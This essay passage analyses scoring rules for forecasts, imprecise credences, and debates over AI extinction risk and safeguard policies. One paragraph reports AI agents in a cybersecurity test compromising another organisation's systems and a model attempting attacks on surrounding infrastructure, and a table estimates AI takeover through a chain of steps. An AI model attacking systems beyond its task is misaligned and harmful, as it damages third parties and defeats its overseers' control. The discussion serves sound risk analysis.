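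The other 34 questions also affect the comparison. The institute reports that many of the resolved questions involved improbable events that did not occur. On the four AI results, the superforecasters' Brier scores add up to 2.28 more than those of the constant 50%. Each 5% forecast for an event that doesn't happen reduces this gap by 0.2475, so ten such questions would cancel it. Under the log score, it would take twelve. The institute's post doesn't give the number of such questions, so we can't say who would have won overall. Counting only the AI surprises applies Pavel's method after the results are in.

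The forecasters erred in both directions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Assuming that technology generally moves faster than people expect would have made these forecasts worse.

There is better evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran on MATH and MMLU, starting in 2021. Forecasters expected too little progress in the first contest and again in the follow-up for 2023, when they already knew about their earlier error. These contests and the tournament reflect much of the same underlying trend, so they aren't independent tests. Still, forecasters who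 keep guessing too low after being told about it should raise their forecasts. Someone who moves from 10% to 30% or 60% to correct a known bias is taking a view, unlike someone who writes 50% because they don't have one.

Someone with no view about AI could also have extended the current trend, a better rule than forecasting 50%. The institute compared the forecasters with this rule and with one that predicted no change. Across the tournament as a whole, individual forecasters failed to beat either. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule.

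Despite the gap on AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. They also disagree on questions that have yet to resolve. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. For events of this kind, a 9% forecast will score better on average than a 1% forecast if more than 5% of them happen under the Brier score, or more than 3.7% under the log score. One outcome isn't enough to estimate that frequency. If Bostrom makes no such statement, both groups will score well, with the superforecasters slightly ahead.

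### Scoring a timeline while nothing has happened

A timeline distribution gives a probability that the milestone arrives by each year, so we can score it before the milestone arrives. If the milestone hasn't arrived after t years, the distribution's log score is ln(1 − F(t)), where F(t) is the probability it gave to arrival within t years.

A forecaster with no idea when an event will happen could spread probability uniformly or log-uniformly over 1 to 100 years from now. The uniform spread gives 4% to the first five years, and the log-uniform spread gives 35%. If the event hasn't happened after five years, their scores are ln 0.96, or −0.04, and ln 0.65, or −0.43. Someone who trusted both equally at the start should then favor the uniform spread by about 60 to 40.

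This is a modest shift, and an early arrival would cause a much larger one in the other direction. If the milestone arrives in the third year, to which the uniform spread gave a probability of 1.0% and the log-uniform spread 8.8%, the log losses are 4.60 and 2.43. The same person should now favour the log-uniform spread by about 90 to 10. Until the milestone arrives, the forecaster who put less probability on the near future always scores better, and someone who was certain it would never arrive has a perfect score. Several years without the milestone are therefore a poor basis for concluding that the pessimists had better judgement.

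Interim scores also can't distinguish between people who agree about the near term. Lena expected the milestone between 4 and 14 years from now, Wim spread his probability evenly over 50 years, and Nora gave an 80% chance to never, but all three gave a 10% chance that it would happen in the first five years.

| Log loss if nothing has arrived | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
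| Lena (late date) | 0.11 | 0.92 | infinite |
| Wim (wide spread) | 0.11 | 0.22 | infinite |
| Nora (never-mass) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The infinite losses come from giving no chance at all to a later date, which a careful forecaster would avoid.

Anyone who scores timelines this way should count each quiet year only once. Scoring the first year, then the second given that the first was quiet, and so on, does this, and those scores add up to the score for the whole period. If a platform instead asks separate questions about arrival within two, three, four and five years, the questions overlap and count the early years repeatedly. After five quiet years, the log-uniform forecaster's losses on those four questions add up to 1.22, nearly three times her loss of 0.43 on the period as a whole.

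A deadline question, such as Metaculus's example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution date, forecasters could exploit this by entering nearly 100% at the start and lowering it later. Metaculus therefore keeps averaging until the scheduled closing date and counts 0 for the time after an early resolution. Suppose an AI milestone arrives two years into a ten-year question. Tom, at 5%, scores −332 for two years and 0 for eight, which averages to −66. If the milestone had not arrived by the deadline, he would have scored +93. When a milestone arrives early, a disbeliever therefore loses far fewer points than in the table for a single forecast, and someone who was right at 80% gets only +14.

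### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Track records are least informative about very low forecasts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor show this with an example in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Forecasters F and G each answer their own set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each set. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. How many forecasts would each have to make for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G?

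Write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. G differs from F only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is of the order of ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Over all events it is of the order of ε² and ε³, or a ten-thousandth and a millionth.
3. Luck matters far more than this. The variance of a score on one event is about 0.1, so the average over N events has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
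4. To bring that below F's advantage, N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ under the log score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score.

Detecting a forecaster's habit of overestimating very small risks would take about a hundred million forecasts under the log score and about a trillion under the Brier score. These are rough orders of magnitude, and keeping the constants that the argument drops gives about two billion and two trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a habit.

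That conclusion depends on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck on events above 1% would cancel out because they would have given the same forecasts. By my calculation, about 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events with true probabilities below 1%. A determined researcher could collect a thousand rare events, but not a thousand that resemble human extinction or the arrival of AGI, and we might learn little about G's caution regarding AI from her caution about floods. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion therefore still holds for AI catastrophes, despite the objection.

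G also has little reason to give up her floor. Suppose she says 1% and F says one in a million about the same kind of event. Each time it fails to happen, F gains 0.01 on her under the log score. If it happens once, she gains 9.2 on him, and he needs more than 900 further non-events to catch up. A forecaster who worries about having missed something therefore loses little by saying 1% if the event doesn't happen, and avoids a much larger loss if it does. Metaculus imposes a similar floor on everyone with its limit of 0.1%, so someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to enter a figure a thousand times higher.

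Suppose one person enters 1% for an AI catastrophe because she has no idea how likely it is and doesn't feel entitled to go lower. Another enters 1% because he is sure it won't happen but fears the penalty if he is wrong. Their scores will always be identical. If he entered one in a million instead, their scores would differ, but too little for anyone to learn from the difference in a lifetime. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives the century, and their log losses will then be 0.030 and 0.004. It would be quicker to ask each forecaster now what evidence would raise their forecast to 10%, since the agnostic should need much less evidence than the disbeliever.

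## Scoring forecasts given as ranges

The scoring rules above grade a single probability, so Ines had to enter 50% or leave the question blank. Suppose a platform lets her enter her actual range for the question about remote jobs, 5% to 70%. Ideally, the platform would reward honest ranges the way proper scoring rules reward honest exact forecasts. Ines would do best by entering 5% to 70%, and someone whose credence is exactly 37.5% would do best by entering 37.5%.

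### Three simple rules

An obvious approach is to pick one probability from the range and give it a Brier score. The platform could pick the midpoint, the probability that scores worst given the outcome, or the one that scores best. Each cell below gives the penalty if the event happens, then the penalty if it doesn't.

| Report | Midpoint | Worst member | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 70% | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.09 / 0.0025 |
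| 37.5% | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.14 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.25 / 0.25 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |

Under the midpoint rule, Ines gets the same score for 5% to 70% as for 37.5%, or for any other range with that midpoint, so she neither gains nor loses by lying about the width of her range.

Scoring the worst member rewards false precision. Ines gets a lower penalty by entering 37.5% than by entering her honest range, whether or not the event happens, so she should pick a number even though she thinks any number would be arbitrary. Scoring the best member rewards wide ranges, because a forecaster who enters 0 to 100% on every question never gets a penalty.

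Mixing the last two rules doesn't help. If the platform averages the best and worst scores equally, the penalty is the midpoint's score plus the square of half the range's width. For Ines, the width adds 0.325², or about 0.11, so she should again enter 37.5%. If the worst score gets only a quarter of the weight, a forecaster should exaggerate her uncertainty. Deepak, whose credence was 50%, would expect a penalty of 0.25 for entering "50%" and 0.19 for entering "25% to 75%".

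### Why no single score works

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, proposed a version of the Brier score for lower and upper probabilities. In 2012 they published a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise forecasts. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, give a slightly more general version. They show that the following assumptions are inconsistent:

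1. A forecast can be any range of probabilities, including a single point.
2. Its inaccuracy is a single number.
3. That number depends only on the forecast and on what happened.
4. Similar ranges get similar scores.
5. If a forecaster may reasonably give one report, she may also give any other report that scores at least as well whatever happens.
6. A rational forecaster finds her own range, and no other, reasonable to report.

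To see why, we can start with the range 20% to 60% and gradually raise the top to 80%, raise the bottom to 40%, lower the top to 60% and lower the bottom back to 20%. The range's penalty *if the event happens* changes smoothly along this loop and returns to its original value. Two different ranges on the loop must therefore get the same penalty if the event happens.

If those two ranges also receive equal penalties when the event doesn't happen, the score can't distinguish them, and a forecaster who holds one may just as well report the other. If the penalties are unequal, one range does as well as the other when the event happens and better when it doesn't, so a forecaster who holds the worse range may report the better one instead. Either way, the sixth assumption fails. This argument doesn't apply to exact forecasts because they lie on a line, and any loop on a line must retrace its path.

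Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a related result that doesn't require similar ranges to get similar scores. They call a rule proper if, under *every* probability in the forecaster's range, an honest report has at least as good an expected score as any other report. Suppose the true chance is 30%. For a forecaster whose range is 0 to 100%, reporting that range must have at least as good an expected score as reporting exactly 30%. For a forecaster whose credence is exactly 30%, reporting 30% must have at least as good an expected score as reporting 0 to 100%. The two reports must therefore have the same expected score, and the same reasoning applies to every other chance. So a forecaster who knows that the event will happen gets no better a score than one who reports 0 to 100%. Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper rule of this kind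 must give every forecast the same score.

Allowing scores to jump does little to avoid the 2012 result. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler concede that a jump might be reasonable in special cases, such as when a range shrinks to a point, but they prove that the score would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere. Allowing infinite penalties doesn't help either. The philosopher Jim Joyce, who defends imprecise credences, would instead drop the assumption that a range's inaccuracy is a single number. If Ines's credence is indeterminate, perhaps her distance from the truth is too, and we should report it as a set of numbers. This may be philosophically sound, but a platform that ranks forecasters or divides prize money would still have to turn the set into a single number.

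### Accuracy and the case against ranges

Some philosophers use similar reasoning to argue that nobody is ever required to have a range. *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (Schoenfield 2017) considers a coin about which you know only that its chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce thinks your credence should be that whole range, because an exact 50% would imply that you had some reason to exclude the other chances. Schoenfield argues that this is inconsistent with Joyce's view that all rules of rational belief derive from the pursuit of accuracy.

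Suppose we measure accuracy from 0 to 1, and your range gets 0.6 if the coin lands heads. As an exact credence in heads rises from 0 to 100%, its accuracy if the coin lands heads moves continuously from 0 to 1, so some exact credence also gets 0.6. That credence must match your range if the coin lands tails as well. Otherwise, the two would be equally accurate on heads and one would be more accurate on tails, and Schoenfield assumes that evidence can't require a state that another matches in one case and beats in the other. Your range is therefore just as accurate as that exact credence however the coin lands, so accuracy can't be the reason you must have the range.

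Joyce could avoid this argument by refusing to measure accuracy with numbers, but Schoenfield has another argument, based on symmetry, about ranges centred on 50%. Such a range and a credence of 50% both treat heads and tails alike, so if one is more accurate than the other when the coin lands heads, it is also more accurate when the coin lands tails. But if the range is never less accurate than a credence of 50%, accuracy can't require 50% even for a coin that you know to be fair. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who wants accuracy to explain why credences should match known chances must deny that these ranges are even *permitted*. She doesn't conclude that everyone needs an exact credence in everything, since it may sometimes be indeterminate what attitude a person has.

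Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept that accuracy gives no reason to prefer ranges, but they don't think ranges need one. They drop the assumption that a forecaster must find every range but her own unreasonable, and require only that she find her own reasonable. They prove that, under some further conditions, any acceptable measure scores a range as if it were one of the points between its ends. One of these conditions is that adding probabilities further from the truth can't improve a range's score. The midpoint rule is one such measure, but they admit that it can't distinguish a range of 0 to 100% from an exact 50%, which makes it useless for getting people to reveal their ranges.

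In their view, the width of a range reflects the quality of the evidence. Carla had much less evidence than Deepak when both said 50%, but their forecasts were equally close to the truth about the next task. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with a man who thinks every nineteenth-century president did. The man is just as accurate about Arthur, but nobody would say his evidence is as good.

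This reply seems right, and it explains why the midpoint rule works for one of our purposes and fails for another. The rule scores Ines as if she had said 37.5%, and Tom, whose range is 0 to 5%, as if he had said 2.5%. It therefore separates the agnostic from the disbeliever, but it can't separate Ines from someone with excellent evidence for 37.5%. Any measure that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler find acceptable would fail to separate her from at least one exact forecaster.

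A rule like this would also let Ines switch between 37.5% and her range whenever she liked. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield criticize the standard accuracy-based approaches for allowing such switching. On their alternative, moving arbitrarily from an exact credence to a range is always irrational, but moving arbitrarily from a range to an exact credence can be rational. Ines could then pick a number when a platform requires one.

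Others still hope to justify ranges by their accuracy. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* finds that some measures of accuracy recommend imprecision, but only when combined with certain decision rules. Singh and colleagues describe a family of scores that the philosopher Jason Konek developed from the Hurwicz criterion, which gives a fixed weight to the worst expected result and the remaining weight to the best. They reply that under any fixed rule of this sort, some misreport still scores as well as an honest report.

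### Drawing the rule at random

Singh and colleagues instead involve the person who will use the forecast, whom they call the decision-maker. A range may leave her unsure what to do, so she needs a rule for combining the probabilities in it, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst. In their first version, she announces this rule before the forecaster reports, then acts on the report and gives the forecaster a share of the resulting payoff. The forecaster can never gain by lying but can sometimes lie without losing anything. For example, if the decision-maker announces that she will use the midpoint, Ines loses nothing by reporting 37.5% instead of her range.

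In the improved version, the decision-maker announces only how likely she is to use each rule. For a yes-or-no question it can work as follows:

1. She announces that she will draw a weight between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. The forecaster reports a lower and an upper probability.
3. The decision-maker draws the weight and goes that fraction of the way from the lower probability to the upper one. If Ines reports 5% to 70% and the weight is 0.2, the result is 18%.
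4. The decision-maker acts on that probability, and the forecaster's score depends on how well the action turns out. If the action is simply to publish the probability, the score can be the ordinary Brier score.

Singh and colleagues prove that an honest report is then the forecaster's only best choice, provided that the draw could produce any weight, the decision-maker's best action is always unique, and that action changes whenever the probability does. The last condition fails for a regulator who can only approve or reject an AI system. She would act the same way on many different ranges, so her payoff would be the same whichever of them the forecaster reported.

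In a simulation, a forecaster's honest range was 40% to 60%. When the decision-maker always used the midpoint, reporting exactly 50% had the same expected score as reporting the honest range. When she planned for the worst case, some other ranges tied with the honest one. With a random weight, only the honest range had the best expected score.

The proof depends on the method's assumption about how Ines assesses her own prospects, which is that she treats the chance of the event as 18% when the weight is 0.2 and as 57% when it is 0.8. Her expected Brier penalty is then smallest if the decision-maker uses the same number, and only reporting her honest range guarantees this for every weight. The next table compares three reports, first as the method assumes Ines would assess them and then by the penalty she would actually get, averaged over the possible weights.

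| Report | Expected penalty, as the method assumes | Average penalty if the event happens | Average penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 70% | 0.199 | 0.426 | 0.176 |
| 37.5% | 0.234 | 0.391 | 0.141 |
| 0 to 100% | 0.225 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The honest range scores best in the first column of figures, but in the other two an exact 37.5% beats it by 0.035 whether or not the event happens. If Ines evaluates the penalties as in those two columns, she should report the midpoint, just as she should when the platform averages the best and worst scores. The random draw avoids the impossibility result only for a forecaster who uses the drawn weight to assess her own uncertainty.

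This assumption is easier to defend for a panel than for one person. Suppose one adviser supplies the lower probability and another the upper, and a coin toss decides which of them gets a Brier score. Each adviser cares only about the tosses that select her, so she should report her actual credence. But Ines gets the penalty whichever end is drawn. Singh and colleagues might answer that her range doesn't tell her how to compare reports, so she needs an outside rule. That is reasonable when neither report is better in every case, but here she can see that 37.5% is better on average whether or not the event happens.

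### Ranges of dates

None of these difficulties affects an ordinary prediction interval for a date. Toby Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years from now. It comes from a single distribution, so it is more exact than Ines's answer, though it looks as vague. It gives a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before the interval and a 10% chance that it arrives after the interval or never. The interval can also be checked against the actual date, which will fall inside or outside it. A probability range for a yes-or-no question can't be checked this way, because the event either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome is a probability that could fall "between 5% and 70%".

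Statisticians can score an 80% interval by its width in years, plus ten times the distance by which the date misses it. Compare Ord with a hypothetical forecaster whose interval is 2 to 12 years:

| Arrival | Penalty for 3 to 100 years | Penalty for 2 to 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| After 8 years | 97 | 10 |
| After 30 years | 97 | 190 |

This rule is proper. Moving the upper end a year later adds 1 to the penalty for certain, but saves up to 10 if the milestone arrives after that end. The extra year is therefore worth adding only while the chance of a later arrival is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the forecaster does best by reporting the dates she considers 10% and 90% likely. (Nora, who has no 90% date, would need to state her never-mass separately.)

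The same method works for other quantities. "AI will be able to do between 5% and 70% of remote jobs in 2030" sounds almost the same as Ines's forecast, but its range covers a share of jobs that somebody could measure that year. If the forecaster says how confident she is in that interval, a platform can score it in the ordinary way.

### What a platform would have to change

Metaculus asks for a single probability on a yes-or-no question, and ForecastBench scores a single probability. It would be easy to let forecasters enter a lower and an upper probability instead, but harder to decide how to score them.

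To use the random method, a platform would have to act as the decision-maker, publish the distribution of weights in advance and draw a weight after forecasting closes. Forecasters would need to trust the draw and accept more luck in their scores. For example, if AI can do every remote job by the end of 2030, Ines's penalty for the same forecast could be anything from 0.09 to 0.90, depending on the weight drawn. The platform would also need a way to combine many ranges into a community forecast, such as publishing the median lower and upper probabilities.

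A platform could instead check a forecaster's ranges against how often events happen. If she says "5% to 70%" on 100 questions and 90 of the events happen, her ranges were probably too low. But someone who always says "0 to 100%" never fails this check, so the platform would also have to reward narrow ranges. Forecasters would then have a reason to claim more precision than they have.

The most practical change would be to keep scoring a single probability and let forecasters add an unscored range. Ines could enter 37.5% for the score and "5% to 70%" as a description of her opinion. She would gain nothing by reporting the range honestly or by distorting it. Readers could then see that she picked 37.5% because the platform required a single number.

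## What follows from having no view

Ines can describe her opinion accurately with a range, but she can't decide what to do from the range alone. People often make that decision by treating the lack of an answer as evidence for one. Some conclude that there is no reason to worry because nobody can know what AI will do, and others that a disaster is likely because nobody can exclude it.

### Cowen's argument

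In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that we should go ahead with AI even though nobody can foresee its effects. In its most defensible form, the argument runs as follows:

1. When the printing press appeared, nobody had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and the same was true of fossil fuels.
2. AI is a technology of this kind, so nobody can predict its medium-term or long-term effects.
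3. The right response is therefore "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely.
4. Long arguments about the future tend towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how everything might be destroyed than how it might hold together.
5. Refusing AI would not keep the world as it is. Americans have lived through an unusual period of physical safety without radical technological change, and that period is ending anyway.
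6. AI offers immense benefits, including help with other threats to humanity, and America currently leads in it.
7. So we should go ahead, and continue to work on making AI safe.

Cowen uses step 5 to answer the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He replies that staying as we are is not an option, so we should ask whether we will get anything in return for the upheaval.

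On this reading, the argument is that the future is uncertain with or without AI, so we should choose the option with identifiable benefits. This doesn't require the premise that AI will turn out well, and it is reasonable if we really are equally ignorant about the dangers of both options.

But Cowen needs forecasts to get from step 5 to step 7. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad, and he thinks international cooperation to slow it down isn't an option. He allows that people can make short-term predictions, perhaps including predictions about cooperation, but according to step 2, nobody can foresee the overall balance of good and bad. The two futures may also differ in how bad their worst outcomes are, since people can recover from most upheavals but not from extinction.

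Step 3 has a separate problem. Someone could think each of 200 mutually exclusive routes to extinction is very unlikely, with a 0.25% chance, and still think extinction is 50% likely.

There are also options besides going ahead or stopping. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner compares these two positions to calls for no restrictions or permanent lockdown during the covid pandemic. He proposes a crash programme of research on controlling AI, modelled on the American effort to produce vaccines. Cowen has funded some research of this kind, so the two may disagree mainly about how urgent it is.

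### Alexander's three readings

Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He adds that people reasoned the same way about when advanced AI would arrive. If you have no idea when something will happen, he observes, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon". (Toby Ord's very broad distribution, for instance, still gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years.)

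Alexander tries three ways of making sense of the argument. The first is that Cowen may mean that new things hardly ever kill humanity, so we should assume a very low risk until somebody gives us a strong reason to raise it. Alexander replies that we have no such base rate for AI, because we have never been in this situation before. He can easily produce two conflicting rates, and anyone who prefers one has to argue for it. None of the roughly hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But by his count, intelligent species have produced more intelligent successors about a dozen times and been wiped out by them every time, which suggests about 100%.

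Or perhaps Cowen means that extinction is only one possibility among many. This is the mistake in Alexander's alien starship example, where someone makes the danger look small by listing a hundred possible endings.

On the last reading, a danger that nobody can prove has a probability of zero. Alexander compares this with early claims of "no evidence" that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question, so there was no evidence that the virus couldn't spread either, but some doctors took the lack of studies as reassurance.

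Alexander also asks what probability Cowen means by calling extinction a "distant possibility". It could be 33%, 5% or 1%, and Alexander suspects that Cowen chose the phrase to sound open-minded while telling people not to worry. The complaint seems fair to me, because Cowen claims "radical agnosticism", which suggests suspended judgement, but also uses the word "distant", which suggests disbelief, about the same question.

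However, none of the three readings includes Cowen's claim that the period of stability is ending anyway. Alexander shows that ignorance doesn't make AI safe, but he doesn't address how a future with AI compares with one without it. Cowen replied to Alexander, and *AI risks* (2023), a blog post from the same month, links to the reply.

*AI risks* also gives the kind of specific case that Alexander wanted. It distinguishes things that are dangerous when left alone, such as hippos and asteroids, from things that are dangerous only when people misuse them, such as knives. It puts AI in the second group, because computers had become vastly better at human-like tasks without showing any sign of resisting their users.

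This disbelief rests on a reason that later evidence can count against. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI then simulated similar conditions and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of tests. The line is therefore no longer flat, though it doesn't simply rise with ability, since OpenAI's more capable Astra model made no such attempts. *AI risks* would need some revision in light of these results, which would not affect a bare claim that the future is unforeseeable.

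### From "cannot be excluded" to "likely"

Listeners can make the opposite mistake with "I can't rule it out" by taking it to mean "it's likely." It means that the speaker does not believe ¬p, or ¬B¬p in the notation used earlier. This is true of Ruth, who believes that AI will be able to do every remote job by the end of 2030, and of Ines, but not of Tom. A listener who hears "it's likely" when Ines says it attributes Ruth's opinion to her, just as a listener who misunderstands "I don't think so" attributes Tom's to her.

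Communities can make this mistake too. The researcher Ben Garfinkel observes that people who study threats to human survival tend to worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to give such a threat a chance of around 10% when you first hear about it. Suppose a group does this for ten independent threats, then analyses five of them well enough to establish whether each is real or harmless. If 10% was right, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that all five are harmless. The group would then be worried only about the five threats it couldn't analyse, each still at 10%.

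The group may still be right to worry. If 10% was a sensible estimate at the start and nobody has learned anything since, it is still sensible. But the threat is still on the list because nobody could check it, so its presence there isn't evidence that it is serious.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten calls arguments over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise, and the other assumes danger until somebody proves safety. Either assumption can be a sensible rule for acting while the evidence is poor, but neither is evidence about AI.

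### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that governments should not base policy on estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They begin with a political principle. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons that they could accept, so if it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from. They consider three ways of persuading a sceptic to accept a probability, and conclude that none works here:

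- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. People have tried to use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. With AI, the unknowns concern technological progress and government, and there is no comparable model.
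- **Track record.** We might trust a forecaster who has often been right before. But if someone who is good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because the two subjects are too different. Scores also can't reveal a habit of overestimating tiny risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor show with the forecaster who never goes below 1%.

Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, despite rewards for persuasive arguments.

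Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Both points are plausible, but we can't infer the size of the bias from them.

They add that a forecaster unsure of the right number has a reason to report the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes estimates that are much too low. I find this less convincing. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Her probability for the event is the average, about 0.5%, and reporting exactly that gives her the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. This is half the higher figure but about 50 times the lower one, because nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the higher figure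 is right. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in a note that the median of her estimates might better express her "true belief", but a government calculating expected deaths needs the average.

Such small probabilities matter in this debate because so many lives are at stake. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Also counting everyone who might ever be born gives far larger totals. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward outweighs any doubt about whether God exists. They fear that governments will stop AI development because of numbers that were not produced by any real method.

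### Accountability, and doubt about safety

Molly Hickman, who has worked at Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, replies that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible" is a claim about how likely it is, and readers can interpret the word in very different ways. A number is easier to compare with other people's, and readers can hold a forecaster to account if she also gives numbers for events along the way.

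For example, suppose Petra puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She says that an AI-enabled attack that shut down a country's power grid would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. To be consistent, she must put the chance of such an attack at one in a thousand at most, because otherwise the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe would alone exceed one in a million. So if such an attack happens, Petra has made a bad forecast or been very unlucky, and we can say so without waiting for a catastrophe.

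This partly answers the complaint about track records, though being right about power grids doesn't prove that Petra is right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasting AI milestones is useful, because forecasters can build a track record at it, but they warn that the milestones must be meaningful. They cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

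Stating a number can also expose a misunderstanding. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower, and they use her remark to show that people interpret probabilities very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have noticed that she meant something different by the word.

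A number is most useful when the forecaster shows how she got it. One reader of AI Snake Oil, an earlier name for Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, breaks the risk of an AI takeover into five steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Reader's probability |
|---|---|
| People build AGI | 95% |
| They build powerful agents before controlling them becomes trivially easy | 65% |
| Their attempts to align those agents with human goals fail | 20% |
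| The unaligned agents are able to take over | 50% |
| No well-behaved AI stops them | 15% |
| All five | 0.9% |

The reader then lowers the estimate further, partly because detailed predictions about the distant future have a poor record. A second reader disputes several of the steps and argues that there are many routes to disaster. If the second reader persuaded us to raise the third and fifth probabilities to 50%, the total would be 7.7%. Neither total is reliable, but the two readers know where they disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters to explain the process and evidence behind each forecast. But an explanation doesn't make a forecast reliable. They praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency, yet consider its estimates far too unreliable to guide policy.

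Other readers object that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know that a policy would raise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in part that the burden of evidence is unequal, because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify doing so. That is a good reason for a government to leave AI unrestricted while the evidence is inconclusive. It does not support the further claim that restrictions would be dangerous. That claim needs its own evidence, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

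They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader agrees but asks whether the policies should also do enough good if the risk is high. A modest reporting requirement, for example, might easily do some good if the risk is negligible but nowhere near enough if it is high.

### When companies must rule a danger out

An AI company can't wait for philosophers to settle the burden of proof before it releases a model. Some companies have therefore written rules that say what happens when their tests are inconclusive. The effect of suspending judgement depends entirely on which kind of rule they choose:

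| Attitude to "this model has the dangerous capability" | Safeguards unless ruled out | Safeguards only if shown |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | Yes |
| Suspended judgement | Yes | No |
| Disbelief | No | No |

Suspended judgement has the same effect as belief under the first rule and as disbelief under the second, so we can't infer what the company thinks from its safeguards alone.

Anthropic had a version of the first rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One of its capability thresholds covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needed the stronger protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) unless Anthropic had determined that it was sufficiently far below this threshold. This was stricter than the rule in the table, because a model that Anthropic believed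 was just under the threshold still needed the protections.

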